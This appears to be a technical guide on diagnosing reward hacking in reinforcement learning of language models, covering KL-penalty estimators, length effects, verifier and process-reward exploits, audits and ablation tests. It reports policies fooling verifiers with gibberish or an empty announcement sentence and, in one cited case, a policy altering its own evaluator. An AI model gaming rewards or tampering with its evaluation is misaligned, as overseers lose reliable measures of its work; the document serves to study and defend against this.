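The *Training FAQ* for TRL, Hugging Face's training library, warns that exploiting such a bug can be much easier than learning the intended task. It names two settings that can cause the bug. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens. A policy that spreads its probability more evenly than the reference model gives each of those tokens a lower probability, but the sampler still picks them. A minimum length has a similar effect, because the software ignores the end-of-sequence token until the response is long enough.

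The FAQ describes a policy that gives the end token a very low probability and the other tokens high probabilities, but the formula requires the reverse. For example, the policy might give the end token 90% and the reference model 10%, while both agree on the relative chances of the remaining tokens. Each forced token then has a log-ratio of log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2. Twenty such tokens total −44, which at β = 0.05 adds 2.2 points to the reward. Hugging Face recommends sampling from the full distribution with no minimum length. The FAQ reports no measured run in which a policy learned the exploit, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for how often it occurs.

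Temperature, which controls how random sampling is, needs the same care. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of OpenAI's early RLHF code, notes that the original code also applies the sampling temperature when computing log-probabilities. In an informal test without this step, KL rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated.

One way to avoid negative estimates is to compute the divergence over all possible next tokens at each position, not just the sampled token. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) develops such an estimator. Each position's value is then at least zero, however the software chose the preceding text. If the sampling settings are wrong, though, the average is still taken over the wrong text.

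### In the reward or in the loss

According to *SeRL* (2025), PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ subtract the penalty from the reward. They then treat the penalty as a constant, and a response with a high penalty gets less reinforcement. GRPO includes the penalty in the loss and differentiates it directly.

The two placements aren't equivalent, because a change in the policy's parameters affects the average penalty both by changing the penalty on each response and by changing which responses the policy produces. The loss accounts only for the former and the reward only for the latter. Whether the omission matters depends on the formula for the estimate. Three are common:

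| Estimator | Formula | Correct on average? | Average gradient in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | k | yes | zero |
| k2 | k²/2 | no | correct |
| k3 | e^(−k) − 1 + k | yes | that of KL(π_ref‖π), with the models swapped |

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) derives all three gradients, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) confirms them. With k1, the penalty only adds noise, even though the logged KL value is correct. The reference model is fixed, so differentiating k1 leaves only the gradient of log π, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples.

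For the same reason, k1 gives the right gradient when it is used in the reward. The k3 estimator, which GRPO uses in its loss, also holds the policy near the reference model, but it minimises a different divergence. k3 is never negative, even for a single token, so logging it can't reveal a sampling mismatch through negative values. A developer can log k1 as well to check for them.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems, with β from 0.05 to 1:

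| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | stable | unstable at some weights |
| k3 | partial or complete collapse at every weight | stable |

The researchers attribute the collapse with k3 to high bias and variance. The direction of the bias may explain why the bias was so damaging. For a one-token response, putting k3 in the reward produces the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π). Training therefore also increases KL(π_ref‖π), which the policy can raise without limit by giving almost no probability to tokens the reference model would use.

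Of the two stable versions, the one with k1 in the reward scored higher. At β = 0.05, the relative improvement for Qwen averaged 6% on maths benchmarks and 19% on university science questions. For Llama, it averaged 16% on maths and 4% on science.

Using k3 in the loss instead of the correct token-level gradient matters less when the policy stays close to the reference model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with β = 0.001 and found nearly the same trade-off between reward and divergence with both. The results differed when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a much larger one, because the two models started far apart.

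A collapse caused by the KL estimator can look like reward hacking. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports a run with k1 in which the KL estimate fell sharply below zero and the gradients grew uncontrollably. If training reuses old samples, the gradient of k1 in the loss no longer averages to zero, and the policy can lower the loss by making those samples less likely. That would produce a negative estimate, although the cause in this run may have been different.

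### A hidden charge for length

The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the divergence can grow with length. Suppose training has changed the policy's style throughout, so that each token adds an average of 0.05 to the log-ratio. A 100-token response then has a log-ratio of 5, and a 1,000-token response has one of 50. With the penalty in the reward and β = 0.05, the penalties are 0.25 and 2.5 points. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the short response scores −0.25 when wrong and the long one scores −1.5 when right, even though the reward has no length term.

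This charge isn't the same as an explicit length penalty, because it applies only where the two models disagree. Tang and Munos give the policy that maximises the reward R minus β times the divergence:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Length doesn't appear in the formula for the optimal policy. Two responses with the same reward have the same log-ratio, however long they are, and if every response earned the same reward, the best policy would be the reference model itself. The pressure to shorten responses comes from drift that spreads across all tokens, either because the policy hasn't yet reached this optimum during training or because the network can't represent it.

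The pressure to shorten responses also depends on where the penalty is applied. When it is computed token by token in the loss, as in GRPO, the gradient ignores how each token affects the penalties on later ones, so it doesn't train the policy to stop early to avoid them. Unexplained shortening is therefore a reason to suspect the KL term when PPO includes the penalty in the reward, but much less so in standard GRPO.

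Singhal and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this account but don't prove it. A heavier KL weight limited the growth of WebGPT responses, but the penalty may simply have kept the policy close to the reference model's shorter answers. If the reference model writes long responses, the penalty can lengthen the policy's responses too. Yeo and colleagues suspected this had happened in their run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

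### When the other terms stop varying

If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero. A KL term in the loss isn't multiplied by the advantage, so it provides the only gradient for that group. As training produces more prompts on which all the responses succeed or all fail, a growing share of the update may only pull the policy back towards the reference model.

If the penalty is part of the reward, GRPO's rescaling would make this stronger. Suppose all sixteen responses are correct, and half have a log-ratio of 5 and half have 7. At β = 0.001 their rewards differ by only 0.002, but dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1. Any positive β would give the same advantages. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so β still scales the penalty's effect.

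These effects follow from the formulas, but Shah and colleagues don't isolate them in a training run. A developer could look for them by logging the size of the KL gradient separately for groups with and without differences in reward. Dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose rewards are all equal, would remove the effect.

### Whether the penalty prevents other exploits

With a 0/1 verifier, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference model's probability of every accepted response by the same factor, whether the response is right or wrong. So for any given prompt, hacks make up the same share of accepted responses as they do in the reference model. In principle, the penalty prevents training from making an existing exploit more common relative to right answers.

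Real policies may not come close to that optimum, because recognising right answers is harder than learning a trick. For example, a trigger that always fools the verifier might appear in one of every 10,000 responses from the reference model. Using it every time adds log(10,000), or 9.2 nats, to the KL divergence (nats are the unit when the logarithm is natural). At β = 0.04, the penalty is 0.37 points. If the policy otherwise solves 30% of problems, the trigger raises the average verifier reward by 0.70, which is more than the penalty. The penalty would exceed that gain only if β were above 0.076.

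The penalty does favour honest improvement where the policy can manage it. Producing only right answers, in the proportions the reference model gives them, would mean a KL divergence of log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats. But on a problem that the reference model never solves, there are no right answers to favour, and the trigger is the only way to get the reward. A policy that always used this trigger could also stay within the KL range of 0 to 10 that Hugging Face suggests, so a modest reading doesn't rule out the hack.

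For learned reward models, the best-known experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" standard in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, from which they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, and they then trained policies against the proxies with PPO. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. It followed

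$$R_{gold}=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where a and b are fitted constants. The score peaks when log d = a/b − 1, and going further makes the responses worse by the gold standard.

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score at any given distance from the reference model stayed the same. The penalty only made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping the training early would have done. It can therefore prevent over-optimisation if the policy settles before the gold score peaks.

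At each distance from the reference model, the proxy score was higher with the penalty, and so was the gap between proxy and gold scores. The exploit therefore looks worse by Wahi's measure, even though the gold score was no lower. The researchers warn that these results may be particularly sensitive to training settings. The gold standard is also a model, and it may share with the proxies some errors that human judges would notice.

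### Rare responses with enormous rewards

A small divergence may not limit the size of an exploit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) write the learned reward as U = Q + X, where Q is the response's true quality and X is the reward model's error. Their argument depends on whether X is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

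If the reward has a heavy tail, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the starting policy. The proof constructs them by making very high-scoring responses slightly more common. Suppose the starting policy has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t, and a new policy raises the chance of scoring above one million to one in 100,000. This adds about 10 points to the average reward but only about 0.0003 nats of divergence. If the starting chance were e^(−t) instead, the same change would increase the divergence by about 10 nats.

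A language model can carry out this strategy because it controls every token and the reward depends only on the finished text. If true quality has a light tail, average quality need not rise above its starting level, since nearly all responses are unchanged and the few that differ get high rewards because of reward error. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the policy that training finds depends on the training dynamics.

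They also prove that if error and quality are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering the KL weight towards zero lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high quality. Independence is the weakest of these assumptions, and they say it seems not to hold in practice. For example, a reward model that favours long answers makes errors that depend on the kind of answer it scores.

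They looked for heavy tails in the scores that two open reward models gave to random token sequences and to text from a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on the random sequences was ambiguous. They also searched for the highest-scoring sequences. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the reference model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so it doesn't rule out worse cases.

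Light tails don't explain the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the reward model's errors depended on response quality, so optimising for error also made responses worse. Their heavy-tail argument doesn't apply to a 0/1 verifier, a format bonus or a capped length reward, because these rewards are bounded and can't produce enormous scores. A policy can still exploit them, but it has to do so often to gain much.

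### What reasoning recipes do

Developers of reasoning models have often reduced or removed the penalty. R1-Zero used a β of 0.001, a fortieth of the DeepSeekMath value, and Chen et al. and Huang et al. trained without the penalty. The *TRL documentation*'s configuration for reproducing Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, also sets β to zero.

In Shah and colleagues' stable runs, lower values of β led to higher scores. But the penalty helped in asynchronous training, where the model that generates responses lags behind the latest update. With Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic task, training was unstable without a KL term and stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, at a β of only 0.005. A developer who removes the penalty from an asynchronous run may therefore cause a collapse unrelated to a faulty verifier.

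Removing the penalty also removes a possible defence against strange outputs. Huang and colleagues' policy fooled a language-model verifier with single characters and long passages of gibberish. If 500 tokens of gibberish averaged a log-ratio of 5 per token, the penalty would subtract 2.5 points even at β = 0.001, which is more than the verifier's reward. For a single character that the reference model would produce once in 10,000 responses, it would subtract only 0.009 points. The penalty might therefore have stopped the gibberish but not the single characters.

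### Blaming the penalty for neutral summaries

The KL term can also get the blame for a change in style. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, studied summaries that became less emotional after RLHF. They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with PPO on Reddit posts and news articles, then divided the gradients among the reward model, the KL penalty and PPO's clipping. They conclude that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative attribution on emotional words, and call it the main cause. The figure comes from splitting each component's attribution into a negative and a positive part:

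| Part of the objective | Negative share | Positive share |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 82% | 18% |
| Clipping | 75% | 25% |
| Reward model | 58% | 42% |

Each row adds up to 100%, so 82% is the negative share of the KL penalty's own attribution. It doesn't give the penalty's share of all negative attribution, which also depends on how large each component is. If the three components were the same size, the KL share would be 0.82/(0.58 + 0.82 + 0.75), or 38%. For that share to be 82%, the KL component would have to be about seven times as large as each of the others.

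The published formula also can't single out emotional words. It defines the KL component as the log-ratio and differentiates it with respect to each token's log-probability, which gives 1 for every token. The code may compute something else, but the published definition doesn't support the conclusion.

Better evidence comes from changing β and repeating the training. The researchers measured how much sentiment scores varied across summaries, with lower variance indicating more neutral writing:

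| Model | β | Sentiment variance |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 0.210 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 |

Variance fell steadily as β rose, so the setting seems to matter. When Krasitskii and colleagues relaxed the penalty only on emotional words, at β = 0.10, variance recovered from 0.121 to 0.158 or 0.167, depending on how far they relaxed it. Both experiments implicate the KL term more convincingly than the gradient shares do.

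The direction of the effect is still hard to explain. The reference model is the model before reinforcement learning, and its variance is 0.210. A stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to that model and its variance closer to 0.210, but the run with the strongest penalty ended with the variance furthest from 0.210. An error in the divergence estimate or its sign could cause this, as could some other difference between the runs. Measuring the divergence at each β would help explain the result. If the divergence rose with β, the penalty was not working as intended. If it fell, the summaries were becoming more neutral while the policy as a whole stayed closer to the reference model.

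A run with β = 0 would show how much variance the reward model removes by itself. The researchers did train models with direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model or an explicit KL penalty. Variance fell in these models too, to between 0.141 and 0.168. That method still compares the policy with a reference model, so the result doesn't rule out the KL term as a cause, but the preference data itself may have favoured neutral writing.

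## Tests that separate the terms

The first tests use only the logs and saved responses of the run that went wrong, so they take the least compute. The next tests are new training runs that change one term at a time. Retraining with β = 0, for example, would help explain the neutral summaries, but it takes much more compute than checking the logs. Splitting the gradient comes last because it takes the most engineering and its result is the hardest to interpret.

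### Logging each term

For each term, a developer should log the mean score, the standard deviation within rollout groups, and its share of the group's reward variance. The mean shows where a rise in reward came from, and the other two show whether the term still influences the update. Counting the groups in which every response gets the same verdict also helps, because only the format and length terms can affect the advantages there.

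Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, logged a reward with five terms. They trained four models to carry out requests by calling tools, external programs such as a calendar or a banking system:

| Term | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.5 | whether each call names a real tool, has the required parameters and runs without error |
| Coverage | 0.5 | share of the reference solution's steps completed in the right order |
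| Tool names | 0.2 | share of calls to tools that the reference solution uses |
| Efficiency | 0.15 | penalty for calls beyond a budget |
| Argument values | 0.1 | share of values that match the reference solution |

In three of the models, most of the gain in validity came by step 150 of 350. Coverage rose the most, and the efficiency penalty shrank towards zero. In the fourth model, which had a much lower learning rate, all the terms barely changed.

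A log like this shows how much each term contributed to the reward, but not how much the term mattered to training. Validity stopped improving early, but two of three benchmark scores fell when the researchers retrained one model without the validity term. A term can influence the first part of training and then saturate.

Gupta and Joshi advise against treating entropy, which measures how varied the policy's token choices are, as a sign that a run is healthy. They recommend logging a trusted reward alongside the training reward, which requires an audit.

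### Auditing successive checkpoints

An audit shows whether responses are correct, which the logs do not. Repeating it at several checkpoints shows when the verifier's errors began to grow, as in Huang and colleagues' audit of 1,000 training queries. The auditor should grade both accepted and rejected responses without knowing which checkpoint they came from.

In the invented run, correctness fell from 0.40 to 0.34. Sample size matters here because, with 500 responses at each checkpoint, that fall is only about twice the standard error of the difference. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint reduces the noise, because some of it comes from differences in prompt difficulty.

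One early audit of the reward isn't enough, because its accuracy can fall later. Gupta and Joshi describe a run that rewarded answers for matching the majority of their group. The share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising. In another study they cite, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from stronger models.

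On tasks with no reference answer, the auditor is often another language model, or a panel of models from different families, as in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Comparing responses can help such an auditor. On a benchmark of artificial hacks by coding agents, Gupta and Joshi report that a language-model detector's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it compared ten records of an agent's work. The score stayed between 0.0 and 0.4 for hacks the benchmark classes as semantic.

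An audit can show that V accepts wrong answers, but not why the policy started giving them. In the invented run, the length term may have pushed the policy towards short guesses that the verifier then accepted.

### Editing responses and rescoring them

To find out which feature of a response earns reward, a developer can change that feature, leave the rest alone, and run every term again. If ỹ is the edited version of response y, the effect on term k is

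$$\Delta_k = \mathrm{mean}\big[w_k\,(r_k(\tilde y)-r_k(y))\big].$$

Several edits are useful for the exploits described so far:

| Edit | Informative result |
|---|---|
| Delete padding or repetition | The term whose score falls was paying for the extra text |
| Move the answer to the required place | If V rises, the parser was missing right answers |
| Reword every step without changing the mathematics | If V falls, it was paying for style |
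| Attach the response to a different question | If V stays high, it depends little on the question |

This test takes little compute because it requires no training. It shows that a term rewards a feature, but not that this reward caused the policy to adopt the feature.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used rewording to examine a policy trained against a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, and the only reward was the score from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. They then had the policy solve AIME 2025 problems and reworded its solutions:

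| Responses | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had added 0.395 to the reward, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%.

The remaining 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy was so low. Rewording preserves wrong steps, and the reward model may give high scores to elaborate wrong solutions however they're worded. The 43% therefore measures how much of the gain depended on wording, and exploitation could account for a much larger share.

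The comparison also lacks a control, because the researchers don't report rewording the responses from before training. In a separate test, rewording ordinary solutions lowered the scores of a larger Skywork model by 0.02 on average. If rewording the responses from before training had the same effect, wording would account for 0.149 of the gain, or 38%.

That separate test had suggested that reward models of this kind were largely insensitive to style. The trained policy's responses evidently had stylistic features that the test solutions lacked. A developer should therefore edit responses from the current policy as well as those in a fixed test set.

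Tiwari and colleagues tried other edits on the ordinary solutions, with these average changes in score:

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Attach a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |

The paper describes Skywork as the model that reliably detects a mismatched question, but by these averages Qwen penalises the mismatch more. Removing the question altogether lowered Qwen's average score by only 0.07, which is a clearer warning.

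A policy trained against the Qwen reward model learned to output a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. Reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The reward model is meant to find the first wrong step, and the sentence contains none. Rewording the sentence would probably not have exposed the exploit, since the new version would contain no wrong step either. The test that removed the question gave a better hint of the problem.

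An unsuccessful search for exploits is weak evidence that none exist. Tiwari and colleagues had also searched for token sequences that would raise the Qwen model's score when inserted before a flawed solution. The best 100-token sequence lowered the score on new problems from 0.287 to 0.245, yet an exploit emerged almost immediately in ordinary training.

### Training on one term alone

Training on a single term also rules out the other terms as causes of a failure. The two policies in *Reward Under Attack* were trained with only a process reward model in the reward, so a format or length term can't have caused their failures. The earlier runs on length alone or format alone served instead as baselines whose rewards carried no information about correctness. Gupta and Joshi recommend format-only and random-reward baselines for this reason.

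A term that fails alone may behave differently when combined with others, but adding a correct term doesn't always help. Suppose the developer adds a perfect 0/1 answer check to the Qwen process reward. If the policy solves 4% of the problems, real attempts earn an average of 0.04 from the check, so they would need more than 0.96 from the process reward to beat the empty announcement, which earns 1.0. Multiplying the two rewards would remove the exploit, because the announcement contains no right answer.

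A term can also do its harm only in combination, like a brevity bonus added to a verifier that accepts short guesses.

### Drop-one runs

A drop-one run tests a term within the full reward. Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B for 350 steps with each of their five terms set to zero in turn. They also tried a version of the efficiency term with a stricter budget. BFCL Multi-Turn, τ²-bench and T-Eval are benchmarks of tool use:

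| Reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| All five terms | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No validity | 23.8 | 30.7 | 74.8 |
| No coverage | 26.6 | 29.0 | 76.7 |
| No efficiency | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| No tool names | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |
| No argument values | 30.6 | 24.5 | 77.6 |
| Efficiency with strict budget | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

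Most scores fell when a term was missing. A fall shows that the term contributed something useful to training, but not that the policy was exploiting it. If anything, it suggests the opposite, since removing an exploited term should improve the policy's answers. But a term can be both useful and exploited. For example, a format bonus may teach a policy to make its answers readable and also reward empty tags.

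A drop-one run can show exploitation only if it measures the suspected behaviour as well as quality. In this study the suspected exploit was making too many calls. Extra calls never lower the coverage term, so a policy can make many of them to raise the chance that some match the reference. The efficiency penalty was meant to prevent this. Counting the calls per task with and without the penalty would test whether it did, but the study reports only benchmark scores for this comparison. The four-point fall on BFCL is consistent with harmful extra calls but does not show that they occurred.

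The strict budget shows that a term's form can matter as much as its presence. The normal penalty applies only when the policy makes over 50% more calls than the reference solution, while the strict version applies from the first extra call. If the reference uses four calls and the policy makes eight, the normal version subtracts 0.025 from the total reward and the strict version subtracts 0.075. The strict version scored lower than no penalty on BFCL and τ²-bench, so a developer who had tried only that version might have concluded that efficiency terms are harmful.

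These conclusions depend on how much scores vary between runs. When Abdelaziz and colleagues repeated the training on data written by a different language model, the same Qwen3-4B model's BFCL score fell by 6.4 points, which they describe as within noise. By that standard, only the strict budget's BFCL loss of 6.6 points exceeds the noise, and barely. The change of data moved τ²-bench by 0.4 points and T-Eval by 1.4, so the τ²-bench loss of 4.2 points without argument values looks more convincing.

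Under GRPO, removing a term also alters the standard deviation of the total reward, which changes the influence of every remaining term. A drop-one run therefore measures the combined effect of removing one term and reweighting the others.

### Four runs and a split

Two terms that reward the same behaviour can hide each other's effects, and a developer can detect this by also changing both together. In the invented run, suppose the developer trains the model again from the start without the length term, with a repaired verifier, and with both changes. The audited correctness of the four runs is:

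| | Original verifier | Repaired verifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the length term | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Without the length term | 0.47 | 0.52 |

(The earlier calculation assumed that the choice between short and long answers was the same for every problem. With a mixture of problems, each change can help on some and not on others.)

Removing the length term alone adds 0.13 to correctness, and repairing the verifier alone adds 0.11. These gains sum to 0.24, but making both changes adds only 0.18. Either change alone could restore the overlapping 0.06, which might come from problems where short guesses were worthwhile only with both the length bonus and the false acceptances.

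The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages the effect of each change over every possible order. If the developer removes the length term first, that adds 0.13. If the developer repairs the verifier first, removing the length term then adds 0.52 − 0.45 = 0.07. The two shares are

$$\phi_L=\tfrac12(0.13+0.07)=0.10,\qquad \phi_V=\tfrac12(0.11+0.05)=0.08.$$

They add up to 0.18, as they always will, because the rule divides the overlap equally.

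Dividing the overlap equally is a convention, and no experiment could show that half of it belongs to the length term. The shares also don't predict how much a repair will achieve. A developer who can make only one change would compare 0.13 for removing the length term with 0.11 for repairing the verifier. If the length term has already been removed, the developer can expect 0.05 from repairing the verifier, rather than the 0.08 that is its share.

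The split is even less informative when the changes have an effect only when made together. In the earlier version of the example, neither change alone made the more accurate way of answering earn more reward. If making both had added 0.18, each change would have a Shapley value of 0.09, even though making only one would have added nothing. Publishing all four results avoids this problem, but the number of runs doubles with each additional term, so the five-term tool-use reward would need 32 runs.

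Random variation between runs can easily exceed these differences. Suppose correctness varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.03. The estimate of the overlap combines four runs, so its standard deviation is 0.06, as large as the overlap. The length term's share exceeds the verifier's by only 0.02, which is the difference between the correctness of two versions, 0.47 and 0.45. The developer would need about 18 runs of each of those versions for this difference to be twice its standard error.

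Real runs can vary much more than that. In the experiment where five of ten runs against a language-model judge collapsed, one clean run after removing a term would be weak evidence that the term caused the collapse. Even if removing it had no effect, four clean runs in a row would occur by chance one time in sixteen.

### Repairing one term from a saved checkpoint

A developer can continue training from a checkpoint in two branches, one with the reward unchanged and the other with a single term repaired. The branches share the same history and can use the same prompts, so comparing them should be less noisy than comparing complete runs. The repair, such as building a better verifier, often takes the most work.

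The result depends on which checkpoint the developer branches from. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that ended up hacking in 99.9% of its responses. If a developer repaired the verifier at that point, only about 1.6% of sixteen-response groups would contain an honest attempt, assuming responses are independent. In the other groups, every response would fail, so V would provide no learning signal from those groups. The policy might keep hacking for a long time, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the verifier wasn't the cause. If the developer instead branched when half the responses were hacks, nearly every group would contain an honest attempt.

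The clearest reported repair of this kind changed only the judge in the experiment with ten runs. Gupta and Joshi report that fine-tuning the judge to reject token sequences known to fool it cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses across two datasets. This is strong evidence that the judge was the cause. However, a new search found sequences that fooled the repaired judges 8.75% to 31% of the time, so the result doesn't prove that they were sound.

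A repair can also work without identifying the fault. In the model with the 99.9% hacking rate, other researchers found an activation pattern that accompanied hacking. Reducing the advantage of responses with that pattern cut the rate to 24.9%, although the flaw in the evaluator remained.

### Working back from the trained model

Sometimes the developer has the trained model but no logs or reward function. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, try to reconstruct the reward from the change in behaviour. Their method relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which implies that

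$$R(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}+\text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

If the policy reached this optimum, then the responses that training made more likely must have had higher rewards. Computing the constant would require summing over all possible responses, so the researchers train a scoring network to pick out the trained model's response when it is mixed with four from the original model.

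They then use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features. Because the scoring network's last layer is linear, the score splits into a sum of contributions from these features. A feature counts as suspicious if it raises the score of known hacked responses and its contribution there is more than two standard deviations above its usual average.

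Beigi and colleagues tested the method on models trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between reconstructed and actual rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They state in their introduction that it was at least 0.89 in every case, but their detailed results contradict this. In a test of length bias, they found 22 suspicious features: eight for verbose elaboration, six for restatement, five for unnecessary caveats and three for padded lists.

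They also used these features to repair the trained model. Further training that penalised the suspicious features raised its win rate against the comparison model, at matched response length, from 50% to 67.2%. An ordinary length penalty reached 56.2%. A simpler method reached 71.8% by fine-tuning the model on the best of its own responses, chosen by a score that excluded any benefit from the suspicious features.

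The reconstruction can identify which behaviour was rewarded, but not which term rewarded it. A feature for padding could appear because of a length bonus, a learned reward model that scores long answers higher, or the length division in GRPO's loss. To separate the first two, a developer would still need to edit the responses and rescore them with the actual terms. The method also requires about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so somebody has to recognise the exploit beforehand.

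### Splitting the gradient

With access to the training code, a developer can calculate how each term pushes the policy at a given step. In GRPO, leaving out clipping and length division, the part of the update that comes from term k in one group is

$$g_k=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{w_k\,(r_{k,i}-\bar r_k)}{\sigma}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

where r̄_k is the group's mean score on the term and σ is the standard deviation of the total reward. These parts add up to the whole update, apart from any KL term in the loss.

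To connect the per-term gradients g_k to an exploit, the developer needs some responses labelled as hacked or honest. Let h be the gradient of the difference between the average log-probability of the hacked responses and that of the honest ones. After a small step of size η, term k changes this difference by about η h · g_k. A positive value means the term makes hacks more likely relative to honest responses.

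All the parts depend on the same σ, so removing one term would change the others. Most optimisers also rescale the gradient using its past values, and a split at one step may not match the effect over a whole run. Such a split can easily mislead when each component's share is calculated from a different total, as with Krasitskii and colleagues' 82% figure. A developer could test a split by using it to predict the result of a run with one term removed, then doing that run.

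Training code can also keep some terms separate from the start. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this for advertising text. Its reward includes length, format, diversity and the predicted click-through conversion rate (how often an ad leads to a click and then a conversion, such as a purchase). It applies penalties for banned words and overused phrases to the tokens that triggered them, while terms such as relevance apply to the whole response. Although this is a training method rather than an attribution test, it makes some of the terms' effects easier to inspect.

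### Checking the tests

A developer can check these tests by planting a known fault and seeing whether the tests detect it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides an environment for this. According to Gupta and Joshi, the researchers planted eight biases in language-model judges. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. Biases less closely connected to the task took longer to exploit.

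Short test runs can miss exploits that start late. A 350-step run like those in the tool-use study would miss an exploit that begins at step 478. Early improvement can also be temporary. Gupta and Joshi describe runs in which the policy tried to alter its own evaluator, failed, stopped trying, and later succeeded. A test that ended during the pause would have made the reward look safe.

The planted-bias study also tested an auditing agent that did not see the judge, and the agent flagged all six hacked runs. This is encouraging, but six runs are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. A detector that catches only 61% of hacked runs would still catch six in a row about 5% of the time. Measuring the agent's false alarm rate would take many clean runs, but only two of the planted biases went unexploited.

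The judge used for an audit can also be fooled. In another study from the survey, policies trained against judges that don't reason before giving a verdict exploited those judges at every size tested. Policies trained against reasoning judges produced responses that also fooled the more trusted judge used for the audit, and they reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative writing benchmark. An audit with that judge alone would have counted this as success. People should therefore read at least some of the highest-scoring responses, and the final audit should use a check that played no part in choosing the repair.

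### From symptom to repair

The first step is to check whether something has gone wrong by auditing the same prompts before and after training. The audit measures how quality changed, how many wrong answers the verifier accepted and how many right ones it rejected. If quality rose and the verifier accepted no more wrong answers than before, the policy may only have learned the format. If quality fell, the logs can show which reward terms still vary within groups and when each one changed.

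The symptom then determines which test to try:

| Symptom | Test | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer responses, no better | Delete the padding and rescore | Length score falls | Reduce or cap the length bonus |
| | | V falls | Correct the reward model's length bias, or charge for redundant items in the metric |
| | | Neither falls | Retrain with a fixed length divisor; if growth stops, keep it |
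| Short wrong answers | Audit the short answers that V accepts | Many are wrong | Repair the verifier |
| | Log the groups in which every answer is wrong | Only the length term varies | Pay for brevity only in right answers |
| Empty thinking tags | Insert full reasoning and rescore | Length score falls | Weaken the brevity term |
| | | No score changes | Make V depend on the reasoning, if the reasoning matters |
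| Low scores on easy problems | Use a flexible parser and read the disagreements | Right answers reappear | Repair the parser, or reward the required format |
| Average log-ratio below zero | Compare the settings for sampling and scoring | They differ | Make them match |

If more than one term rewards the behaviour, the developer should change each one separately and then all of them together, starting from a checkpoint where honest responses are still common. If the budget allows only one run, changing them all together is more likely to stop the exploit, although it won't show which change was necessary.

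Each branch needs an unchanged control and, where possible, several seeds. The developer should compare both audited quality and how often the exploit occurs, and should continue the repaired run for longer than the original took to develop the exploit. A new audit should also look for unfamiliar behaviour, because Yoon and colleagues' first repair replaced evasive answers with repetitive ones.
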